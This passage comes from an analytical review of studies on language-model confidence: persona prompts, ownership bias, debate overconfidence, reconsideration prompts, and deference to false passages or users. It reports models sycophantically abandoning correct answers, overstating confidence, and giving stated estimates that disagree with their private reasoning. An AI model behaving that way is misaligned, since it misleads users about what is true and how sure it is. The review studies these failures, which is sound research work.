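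Low conscientiousness also had the better overall score in all 24 cases, but that score rewards a uniform shift. Let $\bar c_{+}$ be average confidence in right judgements and $\bar c_{-}$ average confidence in wrong ones. The study uses

$$R_O = 1-\bar c_{-}, \qquad R_U = \bar c_{+}, \qquad \mathrm{HMR} = \frac{2R_O R_U}{R_O+R_U}$$

Suppose a model's confidence averages 90% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. Then $R_O$ is 0.15, $R_U$ is 0.90, and the overall score, HMR, is 0.26. If a new personality takes 30 points off every rating, the averages fall to 60% and 55%. HMR doubles to 0.51, even though the gap between the averages is still five points.

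The useful measure here is $R_O + R_U - 1$, which equals $\bar c_{+}-\bar c_{-}$ and doesn't change when confidence shifts uniformly. Under low conscientiousness, $R_O$ rose while $R_U$ was weaker, as would happen if confidence dropped overall. Confidence may also have separated correct from incorrect answers better, but the headline result doesn't establish this.

The confidence ratings did contain useful information. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the human relevance labels from the judgements of all eleven characters, counting the plain model as one. When GPT-4o mini made the judgements without step-by-step instructions, the classifier's agreement with the human labels was 0.321, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the confidence ratings raised it to 0.364. However, much of that gain might have come from the plain model's ratings, since the researchers only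 compared using all eleven sets of ratings with using none.

Personality also changed the judgements themselves. The disagreeable character agreed with human judges more often than the plain model did, perhaps because assistants give high relevance scores too readily and a disagreeable one is stricter. In this task, a role can therefore change the model's threshold for judging something relevant as well as its tone.

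### Whether the answer is the model's own

Every chat has a subtler kind of role framing, because the software marks each piece of text as coming from the user or the assistant. A model that rates its own answer normally sees that answer in the assistant's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this matters by moving the answer. In one version, the user asked a question, the assistant's turn contained the answer, and the user then asked how confident the assistant was. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the same answer.

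They tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and measured confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher each measure was when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, averaged over the six models.

| Measure | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
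| P(True) | +15.8 points | +0.098 | +0.088 |
| Percentage | +18.1 points | +0.179 | +0.195 |
| Phrase | +26.8 points | +0.261 | +0.252 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 26% more confidence corresponds to the average increase when models expressed confidence in phrases. The increase varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentage rose by only 1.5 points, while Qwen3 30B's rose by 35 points and the confidence expressed in its phrases rose by 46.

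A consistent model's confidence in the four options of a multiple-choice question should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total was between 135% and 243% when the options appeared in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared in the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this difference an ownership bias, and suggest that the model trusts an answer in its own message more because it assumes it had a reason to give it.

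On MMLU, though, the researchers put all four options into the assistant's turn, one at a time, so most of the "own" answers that the model overrated were ones it would not have chosen. The bias therefore depends on the label, regardless of who produced the text. The percentage prompt also differed slightly, asking about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

The direction of the effect is surprising because chat models are known for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. But the user in this experiment only presents a question with an answer, without claiming to believe it. A user who insisted that the answer was correct might well get a different rating.

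The effect was smaller on other tasks. For percentages, it averaged 10 points on maths word problems, 8 on common misconceptions and 17 on MMLU questions without listed options. GPT-5.2, the one proprietary model tested, was 11 points more confident on MMLU when the answer was in its own turn, and 22 points more when it answered with a phrase.

Users who want better-calibrated confidence estimates from an assistant can therefore paste its answer into a user message and ask about it there. This takes one extra prompt and no training, and it is probably the best-supported method for this purpose in the literature on prompts. Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) prompt already did something similar by presenting the answer without identifying its author.

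It is less clear how much of the gain comes from better separating right answers from wrong ones. Three-quarters of the rated options are wrong, so lowering every rating would improve both ECE and the Brier score. The changes in ECE for percentages and phrases also almost equal the changes in confidence, as they would if a model that was overconfident throughout shifted all its ratings by the same amount. Some of the change does seem to come from better separation, since one group of wrong answers got a confidence near zero in the user's message and up to 60% in the assistant's. But overall, the ratings of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in both versions.

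### Arguing for a side

Models also become more confident as they argue. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, debate six policy questions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and privately stated its chance of winning after each one. The openings were simultaneous, so each model gave its first estimate before seeing any opposing argument.

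Each of four conditions had 60 debates. In three of the conditions, a model debated a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally capable.

| Condition | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates where both sides claimed at least 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, with estimates made public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
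| Copies, told that the odds were exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

One side wins each debate, so the estimates of calibrated debaters would average 50%. In a single debate, both sides could reasonably feel ahead, because each has seen its own latest speech but not the opponent's. The paper's claim that it is logically impossible for both to claim 75% is therefore too strong. Across 60 debates, however, they can't both be right on average, and an average estimate of 83% is 33 points too high.

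The models' confidence rose after counter-arguments, but the counter-arguments may not have caused the rise. The models were also writing more speeches for their own side and may have been swayed by their own arguments, which would be consistent with ownership bias. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, putting their chances of winning at 65% on average, although their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

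The last condition is in effect a reminder, and it worked better than most. Telling the models the odds lowered their average confidence to exactly 50% at the start and kept it from rising far. But the reminder gave them the right level of confidence, so it can only be used when someone already knows that level.

Prasad and Nguyen also compared the stated estimates with the models' private written reasoning. Fewer than about half of the private notes contained a number. When they did, it disagreed with the stated estimate in 9% of cases in debates between different models and in 20% when copies of a model made their estimates public. Making estimates public may therefore make such disagreements more common.

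### What expert roles do to accuracy

Higher confidence from a model told it is an expert would be harmless if the role also improved its answers. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether expert roles improve answers, using nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and maths. Some roles were fixed for a whole task ("an expert in biology"). Another model wrote the other roles to suit each question, at three levels of detail (for example, history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation).

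Expert roles helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of role. The best case was Llama 3.1 70B playing a moderately specialised expert, which did significantly better on 37% of tasks and worse on none. Gemma 2 27B playing a narrow specialist did worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11%. An expert role therefore improves performance modestly on average, with some risk of making it worse.

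Irrelevant details also mattered, which is more worrying. Telling a model its name or favourite colour could lower its accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. That figure is a worst case, based on the most harmful name or colour in each group, and the worst of a dozen noisy results will look bad even if names have no effect on average. But a model's knowledge of algebra doesn't depend on its name, so any real effect comes from how the model uses its knowledge.

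People who give a model an expert role often want a certain kind of answer, which benchmarks may not measure. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned a role, and ran each request with and without the role on eight models. An automated grader scored the replies. The table shows how much the role changed the scores of five of the models, in percentage points of each scale.

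| Model | Expert depth | Correctness within the field | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Following explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.0 | −17.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −30.1 |

The clearest effect is that a model told to be a cardiologist was much worse at obeying simple, checkable instructions, such as to use no commas. Ji and colleagues also conclude that roles lead models to add unsupported citations, statistics and other specifics, but the changes on that measure are small and go the other way for two of the eight models. They summarise PRISM (Hu and colleagues, 2026) as finding that expert roles help on tasks that depend on alignment training and hurt on tasks that depend on retrieving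 knowledge. If that is right, a role is least useful for factual questions, where users most need to know how sure the model is.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini's answers to 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, law, finance and other fields under different role prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. A general expert role raised the grade for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. With a more closely matched specialist role, depth rose to 3.92 and accuracy was 4.01. The roles made the answers sound more expert without making them more accurate, so a reader who takes specialist language as a sign of reliability would trust them more than they should.

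### Telling a model to think again

Reminders are meant to improve both the answer and the confidence in it. The most common one is a request to reconsider. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) tested its effect on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2, using 187 yes-or-no questions about causation and 250 arguments to classify as valid or invalid. After each answer, right or wrong, they wrote "Please think again carefully".

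With only two options, changing a wrong answer makes it right and changing a right answer makes it wrong. If a share $a$ of the first answers is right, and the model changes a share $r$ of its right answers and $w$ of its wrong ones, accuracy becomes

$$a' = a(1-r) + (1-a)w$$

Changing answers improves accuracy only if $w/r$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the model's initial accuracy and $w$ and $r$ are the rates at which it changes wrong and right answers. A model that starts at 67% accuracy has about twice as many right answers as wrong ones, so it must change wrong answers at least twice as often as right ones to break even.

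Whether the model keeps its answer is also a signal of confidence, and its AUROC is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(w-r)$. The last column shows the AUROC calculated from the study's figures.

| Task and model | Accuracy before → after | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | AUROC of keeping the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causation, GPT-4o | 67% → 66% | 13% | 23% | 0.55 |
| Causation, GPT-4 Turbo | 70% → 60% | 51% | 86% | 0.68 |
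| Causation, Mistral | 68% → 45% | 80% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Arguments, GPT-4o | 62% → 66% | 12% | 30% | 0.59 |
| Arguments, GPT-4 Turbo | 66% → 45% | 83% | 98% | 0.58 |
| Arguments, Mistral | 68% → 33% | 98% | 99% | 0.51 |

All the models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But only GPT-4o became more accurate, and only on the arguments. The others mostly just reversed their answers. Mistral reversed nearly every verdict on the arguments, and its accuracy on them fell from 68% to 33%.

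The results also show how a demonstration of self-correction can mislead. When pressed to reconsider its verdicts on arguments, GPT-4 Turbo fixes 98% of its mistakes but also abandons 83% of its correct verdicts. Someone who asked it to reconsider only when it was wrong would see the fixes but not the abandoned correct verdicts.

The wording of the request greatly affected how often models kept their answers. On the causation questions, Mistral kept only 13% of its answers when simply told to think again, but 98% when the researchers first asked for its confidence and then explained that they always ask models to double-check. GPT-4 Turbo went from 39% to 65%. A bare "think again" probably suggests to the model that it was wrong, and explaining that the request is routine removes that hint. Having just stated high confidence may also make the model more likely to keep its answer.

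Stated confidence did little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones on either task. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo reported 100% confidence in every one of their verdicts on the arguments. On the causation questions, GPT-4o reported at least 95% confidence in 40% of its first answers and, after reconsidering, in 66% of its second answers. Its accuracy was 67% both times. When a rating of 95% or more was used to predict which answers were correct, the AUROC rose only from about 0.61 to about 0.63, so reconsidering mostly raised GPT-4o's confidence and barely improved how well it separated correct answers from incorrect ones. GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC rose from about chance to 0.57, while its accuracy fell from 71% to 65%.

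These results come from 2024 models that had to answer briefly, so they may not apply to reasoning models, which check their work before they reply. Even closely related models can react very differently. In the argument task, GPT-4 changed 83% of its answers and its successor GPT-4o changed 18%, although Pawitan and Holmes describe their accuracy as similar. How readily a model changes its answers can evidently shift from one release to the next without any change in how much it knows. Mei and colleagues found that asking reasoning models to look for flaws helped some but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, which also suggests that no wording works for every model.

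### Caution, permission to abstain and penalties

Asking a model to be cautious, letting it say "I don't know" and warning it about penalties are all meant to reduce wrong answers. Each also risks losing correct ones, because the model may abstain when it would have been right, or a user may ignore a correct answer that the model gave with low confidence.

A cautious prompt that lowers every rating equally doesn't help a user separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose she accepts only answers with at least 80% confidence, and the prompt takes 10 points off every rating. She will now accept only the answers that would have been rated 90% or more without it. Raising her cutoff to 90% would have had the same effect, including the same loss of right answers. A cautious prompt helps only if it lowers the ratings of wrong answers more than those of right ones, and there is little evidence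 that it does. The "cautious" role had almost no effect on ChatGPT, and the anxious and careless personalities mainly seem to have lowered the ratings.

Permission to abstain works differently, because the model itself has to apply a confidence cutoff. Most of the models that Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested applied one sensibly, but Llama 3.1 70B hardly ever abstained, so permission isn't enough for a model with a strong tendency to answer.

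Kalai and colleagues tested a method on GPT-5 that is a useful baseline for instructions to admit ignorance: abstaining whenever two answers to a question disagreed. About four in five of the withheld answers were wrong, whereas withholding answers at random would have removed slightly more right answers than wrong ones. An instruction to admit ignorance should come at least close to four in five, since the baseline needs only one extra sample and a comparison.

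Stating the penalty for a wrong answer gives the model a definite cutoff for when to answer, but the four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points. Fewer than 75% of their attempted answers were right under the first penalty, and fewer than 90% under the second. The warning may have prevented some errors, but the models still answered many questions they should have declined.

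Betting is another way to penalize overconfidence. Pawitan and Holmes asked their three models to offer fair odds on each causation answer and warned that someone could take either side of the bet, which makes honest odds the safest response. The odds had no significant relation to accuracy for GPT-4 Turbo or Mistral, and Mistral offered odds better than 2 to 1 on 95% of its answers. GPT-4o's odds were somewhat related to accuracy, but it offered even odds 55% of the time, which on a yes-or-no question amounts to claiming no idea, even though it got about two-thirds of the questions right. Prasad and Nguyen had told their debaters to think of each estimate as a dollar amount, to encourage more careful estimates, but the average was still 73% before the first exchange of arguments.

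## When models trust the prompt over what they know

Roles and reminders mostly change how confident a model sounds. A false passage or a user's mistaken claim can do more damage, because it can lead the model to abandon a correct answer. One explanation is that models are poor at assessing how reliable their own memory is, which makes it hard for them to tell when to rely on a passage instead.

### When the prompt should win

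Suppose a model remembers one answer and a passage in the prompt gives another. Let $m$ be the probability that the model's memory is right on this question and $c$ the probability that the passage is right. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of memory, once the two disagree, are

$$\frac{m(1-c)}{c(1-m)}$$

which is above 1 only when $m$ is greater than $c$. Against a passage with an 80% chance of being right, a memory that is 90% reliable wins by 9 to 4, and one that is 60% reliable loses by 8 to 3. The model should therefore reject the passage on one question and accept an equally good passage on another. It can do this only if its confidence in its memory varies with how reliable that memory is. A model that is 90% sure of everything will trust its memory both times.

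A model is often right to defer to the prompt, because its memory doesn't cover events after training or a company's private files. Sometimes the prompt determines the right answer. If a user redefines π for an exercise, the model should use the user's value. A model that ignored the prompt altogether would get a perfect score on a test that counted only how often models resist false passages.

A model may follow a prompt that contradicts its memory for reasons other than poor self-assessment. It could judge its memory well but misjudge the passage, or it could have learned in post-training to follow the prompt whatever it remembers. P(IK) rises when the prompt contains a relevant source or a correct hint, so a model's self-assessment can reflect help from the prompt. A better test of self-assessment is whether the model follows contradictory prompts less often when its memory is more reliable.

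### A test of both mistakes

*Intuitive or Dependent?* (Ying, Cao and colleagues, 2023) presents an early test of both whether models abandon a correct memory and whether they ignore a correct passage. It uses 11,684 multiple-choice questions from four existing sets, 8,341 of them factual and 3,343 about common sense. Each question came with one passage that supported the right answer and another, written by ChatGPT, that supported a wrong one. For factual questions, ChatGPT rewrote the genuine passage, replacing the right answer with the wrong one.

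A model first answered each question without a passage. If it was right, the researchers asked again with the misleading passage, and if it was wrong, they asked again with the correct one. Vulnerable robustness (VR) is the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct with the misleading passage. Resilient robustness (RR) is the share of initially wrong answers that became correct with the correct passage.

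A third measure, the decision-style score, ignores which answer is correct:

$$S = \frac{N_{\text{kept}} - N_{\text{switched}}}{N}$$

Here $N_{\text{kept}}$ is the number of questions on which the model kept its first answer, $N_{\text{switched}}$ is the number on which it switched to the passage's answer, and $N$ is the total number of questions. A score of 1 means the model always relies on memory, which Ying and colleagues call an intuitive style. A score of −1 means it always follows the passage, which they call a dependent style. They call a model with a score near 0 rational if it also chooses well, and irrational if it doesn't.

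One question is about the likely cause when someone keeps waking at night with a lot on their mind. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, correctly chose depression. After being given a passage claiming that happiness can cause excitement and overthinking, it switched to happiness and added an explanation about the "fight or flight" response. The item therefore counted 0 towards Bard's VR and −1 towards its style score. It would have counted 1 towards both if Bard had kept its original answer, or 0 towards both if Bard had switched to a different wrong option, such as discomfort. The item doesn't count towards Bard's RR because Bard had answered correctly without help.

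ChatGPT, by contrast, first answered that the European Movement's goal was economic deregulation. After reading a correct passage, it switched to European integration, which counted 1 towards its RR and −1 towards its style score. ChatGPT's correction and Bard's mistake therefore count the same in the style score.

The table gives the results for all seven models. The last three columns concern roles.

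| Model | VR | RR | Style score | Change in style score between roles | Average of VR and RR, no role | Best average with roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50% | 88% | −0.10 | 0.80 | 69% | 80% |
| Bard | 54% | 68% | −0.01 | 0.68 | 61% | 74% |
| ChatGPT | 32% | 79% | −0.43 | 0.45 | 56% | 63% |
| Claude | 34% | 57% | −0.43 | 0.39 | 45% | 60% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 24% | 62% | −0.46 | 0.31 | 39% | 55% |
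| Vicuna 13B | 25% | 48% | −0.31 | 0.27 | 36% | 44% |
| Llama 13B | 20% | 21% | +0.39 | 0.15 | 20% | 33% |

(The paper gives GPT-4's RR as 81% in another place, and Llama 2's average should be 43% by its own formula.)

Every model was better at using a correct passage than at resisting a false one, although the original Llama was bad at both. Even GPT-4 and Bard kept their right answers only about half the time when given a false passage.

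Models sometimes had good reason to follow the passages. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and the test counts those lucky guesses as knowledge. Without a passage, Vicuna got only 17.7% right on one of the factual sets, which is below chance, so it may have known little about those questions. Some of the misleading passages were also defensible. One supports "pizza" as the place to find a hamburger on the grounds that pizza places often serve hamburgers, which is true.

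The style score is harder to interpret than its labels suggest, because the ideal score depends on how much the model knows. A model that always chose correctly would keep its answer on every question it knew and follow the passage on the rest. If it knew a share $a$ of the answers, its score would be $a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$, which is zero only if it knew exactly half. ChatGPT knew about 63% of the full set, so always choosing correctly would have given it a score of about +0.26. Its actual score of −0.43 therefore indicates too much deference to the passages.

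Ying and colleagues attribute the dependent style to instruction tuning (post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions), partly because the original Llama had none and scored +0.39. But Llama abandoned 80% of its right answers when given a misleading passage. Its high score must come mainly from repeating wrong answers after reading a correct passage, which doesn't show that it trusts what it knows.

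### Roles that favour memory or the passage

Ying and colleagues tried to change how much the models relied on the context over their own knowledge by giving them two roles. The intuitive role described the model as an all-knowing expert and told it not to believe any word of the context. The dependent role described it as an uneducated minor with virtually no knowledge and told it to answer only from the context.

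The fifth column of the table shows the difference between each model's style scores in the two roles, on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference was largest for GPT-4 and smallest for the original Llama. The three models whose results were plotted separately (GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2) resisted false passages best in the intuitive role and used correct ones best in the dependent role. Both roles included a direct instruction about the passage, which may have mattered more than the character.

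The last column combines the intuitive role's scores on false passages with the dependent role's scores on correct ones. Only someone who already knows which passages are false could get these scores. Ying and colleagues suggest choosing the role according to how good the search results are likely to be. That is sensible, but it leaves the developer to judge the quality of the search results, which the model should have done.

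### Warnings about misleading passages

A warning that the passage might be wrong leaves the model to judge whether it is. Ying and colleagues wrote 12 instructions with such a warning and 12 without, and chose the best of each kind for ChatGPT and for Vicuna.

| Model | Misleading answers chosen, without → with warning | Invalid answers, without → with warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3,902 → 3,638 | 637 → 892 |
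| Vicuna 13B | 2,496 → 2,216 | 267 → 1,035 |

The warnings reduced the number of misleading answers but produced more invalid ones, which include "I don't know", and overall robustness stayed about the same. That result depends on the scoring, which gives an admission of ignorance the same zero as a false answer, even though the admission would be better for a user. Kalai and colleagues object to this kind of grading.

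With the warnings, however, Vicuna gave 768 more invalid answers and only 280 fewer misleading ones, so at least 488 of the new invalid answers replaced answers that were not misleading. Some of the replaced answers were probably correct, since the count of invalid answers includes questions with correct passages. Worked examples of how to treat the passage didn't reliably help either, even when all the examples were correct.

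### Whether confidence predicts giving way

Ying and colleagues sorted questions into known and unknown, which leaves out how sure a model was. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured this with token probability, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Six models answered each question without a passage, and then with passages in which the researchers had changed the answer by amounts ranging from slight to absurd.

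GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It switched to the figure in the prompt's passage when that figure was 30 mg, but also when it was 45 mg. It kept its answer of 20 mg when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Across the questions, models followed a passage less often the further its answer was from their own.

The table covers conflicts in which either the model's memory or the passage was right, but not both. In the remaining cases the model gave some other answer.

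| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong passage | Adopted the wrong passage's answer | Adopted a right passage's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

If the passage were right in half of these conflicts, a model that always copied it would score 50%. Llama 3 averaged 50% and GPT-4o 61.5%, so neither did much better on this measure than a model that always copied. Claude Opus averaged 74.3%.

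Wu and colleagues could obtain token probabilities for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. In all six subjects, these models followed the passage less often when they had given their first answer a higher probability, though the relationship was often weak. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, meaning that going from almost no confidence to almost complete confidence lowered the rate of following the passage by 10 to 45 percentage points.

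A steeper slope wouldn't necessarily have been better, because the probabilities were unreliable. Without a passage, Llama 3 gave its answers an average probability of 73% and got 23% of them right. GPT-4o averaged 68% and got 47% right. A model that relied on these probabilities would reject many passages it should accept, so better calibration would improve how it chooses between its own answer and the passage, as well as what it tells users.

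The probabilities still contained information that the models didn't fully use when answering. Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities of GPT-4o's answers with and without the passage and kept the more probable answer, which raised accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. But answers given with a passage tend to have very high probabilities, since the model can copy the words. The researchers therefore ranked the probabilities separately for answers with and without a passage, then compared the ranks, which raised accuracy to 75.4%. Randomly switching to the answer given without the passage, with the same rate of wrongly ignored passages, gave 57.5%.

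The ranking rule also made GPT-4o ignore more correct passages. When the passage was wrong, the model adopted it in 21% of conflicts instead of 61%, but when the passage was right, the model stuck to its own wrong answer in 17% instead of 4%. By these figures, the rule reduces errors overall only if the passage is wrong in more than about a quarter of conflicts. Wu and colleagues deliberately included far more errors than a search engine would normally return, so the share could be lower than that in ordinary use.

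The instruction also mattered. GPT-4 followed the passage less often when told to use reasonable judgement than when told to adhere strictly to the passage. Its choice also depended more on its prior confidence under the looser wording, with the rate of following the passage falling faster as that confidence rose.

### Irrelevant and additional text

Wu and colleagues also added four related documents to the one containing the answer. When that passage was wrong, GPT-4o adopted its answer in 38% of cases, down from 58% with one document, and kept its own right answer in 54%, up from 36%. Its use of correct passages fell from 90% to 87%. For Claude Opus, adoption of wrong answers fell only from 29% to 24%, while use of correct passages fell from 90% to 78%. The extra documents may have diluted the false claim or contained evidence against it, so their effect can't be put down to distraction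 alone.

Random text isolates the effect of distraction better. *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation* (2024) compares accuracy on the same questions when the prompt contains random information and when it repeats a false statement. The table gives the results for the first of two prompts.

| Model | Nothing added | Random information | False statement twice | False statement ten times |
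|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 95.8% | 75.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2% | 91.4% | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 86.6% | 35.2% | 26.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 82.9% | 73.4% | 23.1% | 15.8% |

Random text lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points. Sensible deference to the prompt can't explain this drop, because the text offered no alternative answer. The false statements lowered accuracy much more.

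### Repeating a false claim

Repeating a false sentence ten times instead of twice lowered accuracy by another 6 to 9 points, even though the extra repetitions give a reader hardly any more reason to believe it. A single false statement could make a model less confident in its answer, but further repetition made it more confident while it got more answers wrong. This makes confidence a poor way to spot these errors.

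Psychologists call the tendency to believe repeated statements the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes an experiment by Griffin and colleagues (2023) that found this effect in an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The model rated repeated statements as truer but not as more interesting or important, so repetition hadn't raised all its ratings.

In a larger study in *Scientific Reports*, Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues (2026) made up 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated them in conversation to seven models, in some cases 50 times, according to Financial Express. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but had accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. In 34 of 100 sequences, it went back and forth between rejecting and accepting the same claim. With repetition, the rate of affirming false statements ranged from 12.3%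 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this weakness may have been mostly limited to older or weaker models.

Kelley adds in *Study*, the University of Arizona's account of the research, that all seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics. The self-assessment view would predict this, since a model has more reason to doubt its memory of such topics. But weaker memories of obscure topics may be enough to explain the result, even if models have no estimate of how weak those memories are.

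Four of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all of their false affirmations when the researchers showed them those affirmations again in new conversations. Evidently the models still had the knowledge, but the earlier conversation had kept them from using it.

### Users' wrong suggestions

Users also argue with models, and a model should sometimes change its answer in response. The DuET-PD test therefore uses a simulated user who tries to correct the model in some conversations and mislead it in others. A*STAR Research, published by the Singapore agency behind the test, reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 55.85% to 27.32% when the user tried to mislead it. Among the nine models tested, newer open models tended to be more sycophantic. One of the researchers blames training that puts helpfulness ahead of truth.

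A model may accept a claim that it has already judged false. In an experiment that one of its researchers describes in Stuff (2026), models wrote true and false statements about a film or book and judged them in a separate conversation. When the researchers then challenged each model with its own false statements, models sometimes accepted what they had just rejected. The idea for the experiment came from a question about *Good Will Hunting*. ChatGPT confidently described a scene with a Hitler reference that the film doesn't contain, according to QOSHE's *You can persuade AI models to accept falsehoods as truth, study shows* (2026), a copy of the same researcher's article.

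An instruction can sometimes get a model to use what it knows. In *When helpfulness backfires*, users asked for medical text that made sense only if two names for the same drug referred to different drugs. When told in the prompt that they could refuse, GPT-4o refused 31 of 50 requests and GPT-4 refused 32, while the Llama models behaved much as before. For GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, a hint to recall the relevant facts helped most. If such a hint helps, the model already had the knowledge but hadn't applied it to the request.

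### Searching the web

A model with a search tool has to decide whether to rely on its memory before it sees any passage. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, updated with tests from August 2026) studied four models on 783 factual questions that they could in principle answer from training. Each model answered every question once with search off and once with search available, and stated its confidence both times. The last column gives the Brier score that each model would have got with search available if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

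| Model | Accuracy, without → with search | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% → 90.7% | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% → 86.8% | 0.08 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.41 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% → 84.6% | 0.10 → 0.27 | 0.11 → 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% → 74.7% | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.33 | 0.25 |

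Search made every model more accurate but, on these figures, worse calibrated. The figures can't support Kale's conclusion that search made the models systematically overconfident. A model that always claims 100% confidence is as overconfident as possible, and its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate. All four models had ECE and Brier scores above their error rates, so either they stated low confidence in many right answers or the figures contain an error. The result is still a reason to recheck calibration when search is on.

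The decision to search is more informative. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 102 of the questions without searching and got about 79% of them right. It searched for the other 681, and with search switched off it had got only 36% of those right. So it mostly searched where its memory was weak, which is a practical use of self-knowledge. It was also cautious, looking up three-quarters of the questions it could answer unaided.

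When Haiku searched, it corrected 295 of its 438 wrong answers and kept 210 of its 243 right ones, a loss of 14%. The models in *ClashEval* lost far more of their right answers to false passages. But real search results are often right, so deferring to them is much safer than deferring to passages that researchers have altered. The matching counts for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 don't fit their overall accuracy.

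A second set contained 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models were trained, so relying on memory was a mistake. The models searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of these questions and were wrong on every question they answered without searching. With search available, their accuracy was only 61% to 71%. It rose to between 85% and 91% when Kale instead gave them a summary of the top two Google results.

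Across both sets, most errors after a search came from a poor query or a poor source, and only 7% to 17% from misusing a good source. For example, when asked who was president of Mozambique in 1996, a model sent a sensible query but then cited a newspaper article from 1975 and named Samora Machel, who had died in 1986.

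## What calibration training does to hallucination and reliance on the prompt

Calibration training can make a model's confidence more realistic on average without helping a user find its wrong answers. It may also leave the model just as likely to make false statements or to copy a false passage from the prompt.

### Better sorting or lower numbers

Most models are overconfident, so training could improve their calibration just by lowering every confidence rating. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this with RLCR, the training reward that combines correctness with a Brier penalty.

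Before training, the researchers had three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B) answer each of a large set of maths problems ten times and state their confidence. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers got the same few high values as right ones. They call this starting distribution the confidence prior.

Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The model still used only a few confidence values for each question, and training mostly shifted probability among them. Its confidence also varied too little with difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

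The test results are more favourable to RLCR. The table gives accuracy, AUROC and ECE, in that order, averaged over eight maths benchmarks and eight benchmarks in other subjects, most of them factual. C3RL is another reward that takes confidence into account. CalibSFT, the researchers' own method, adds a stage of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths | Other subjects |
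|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% / 0.719 / 0.344 | 45.4% / 0.657 / 0.469 |
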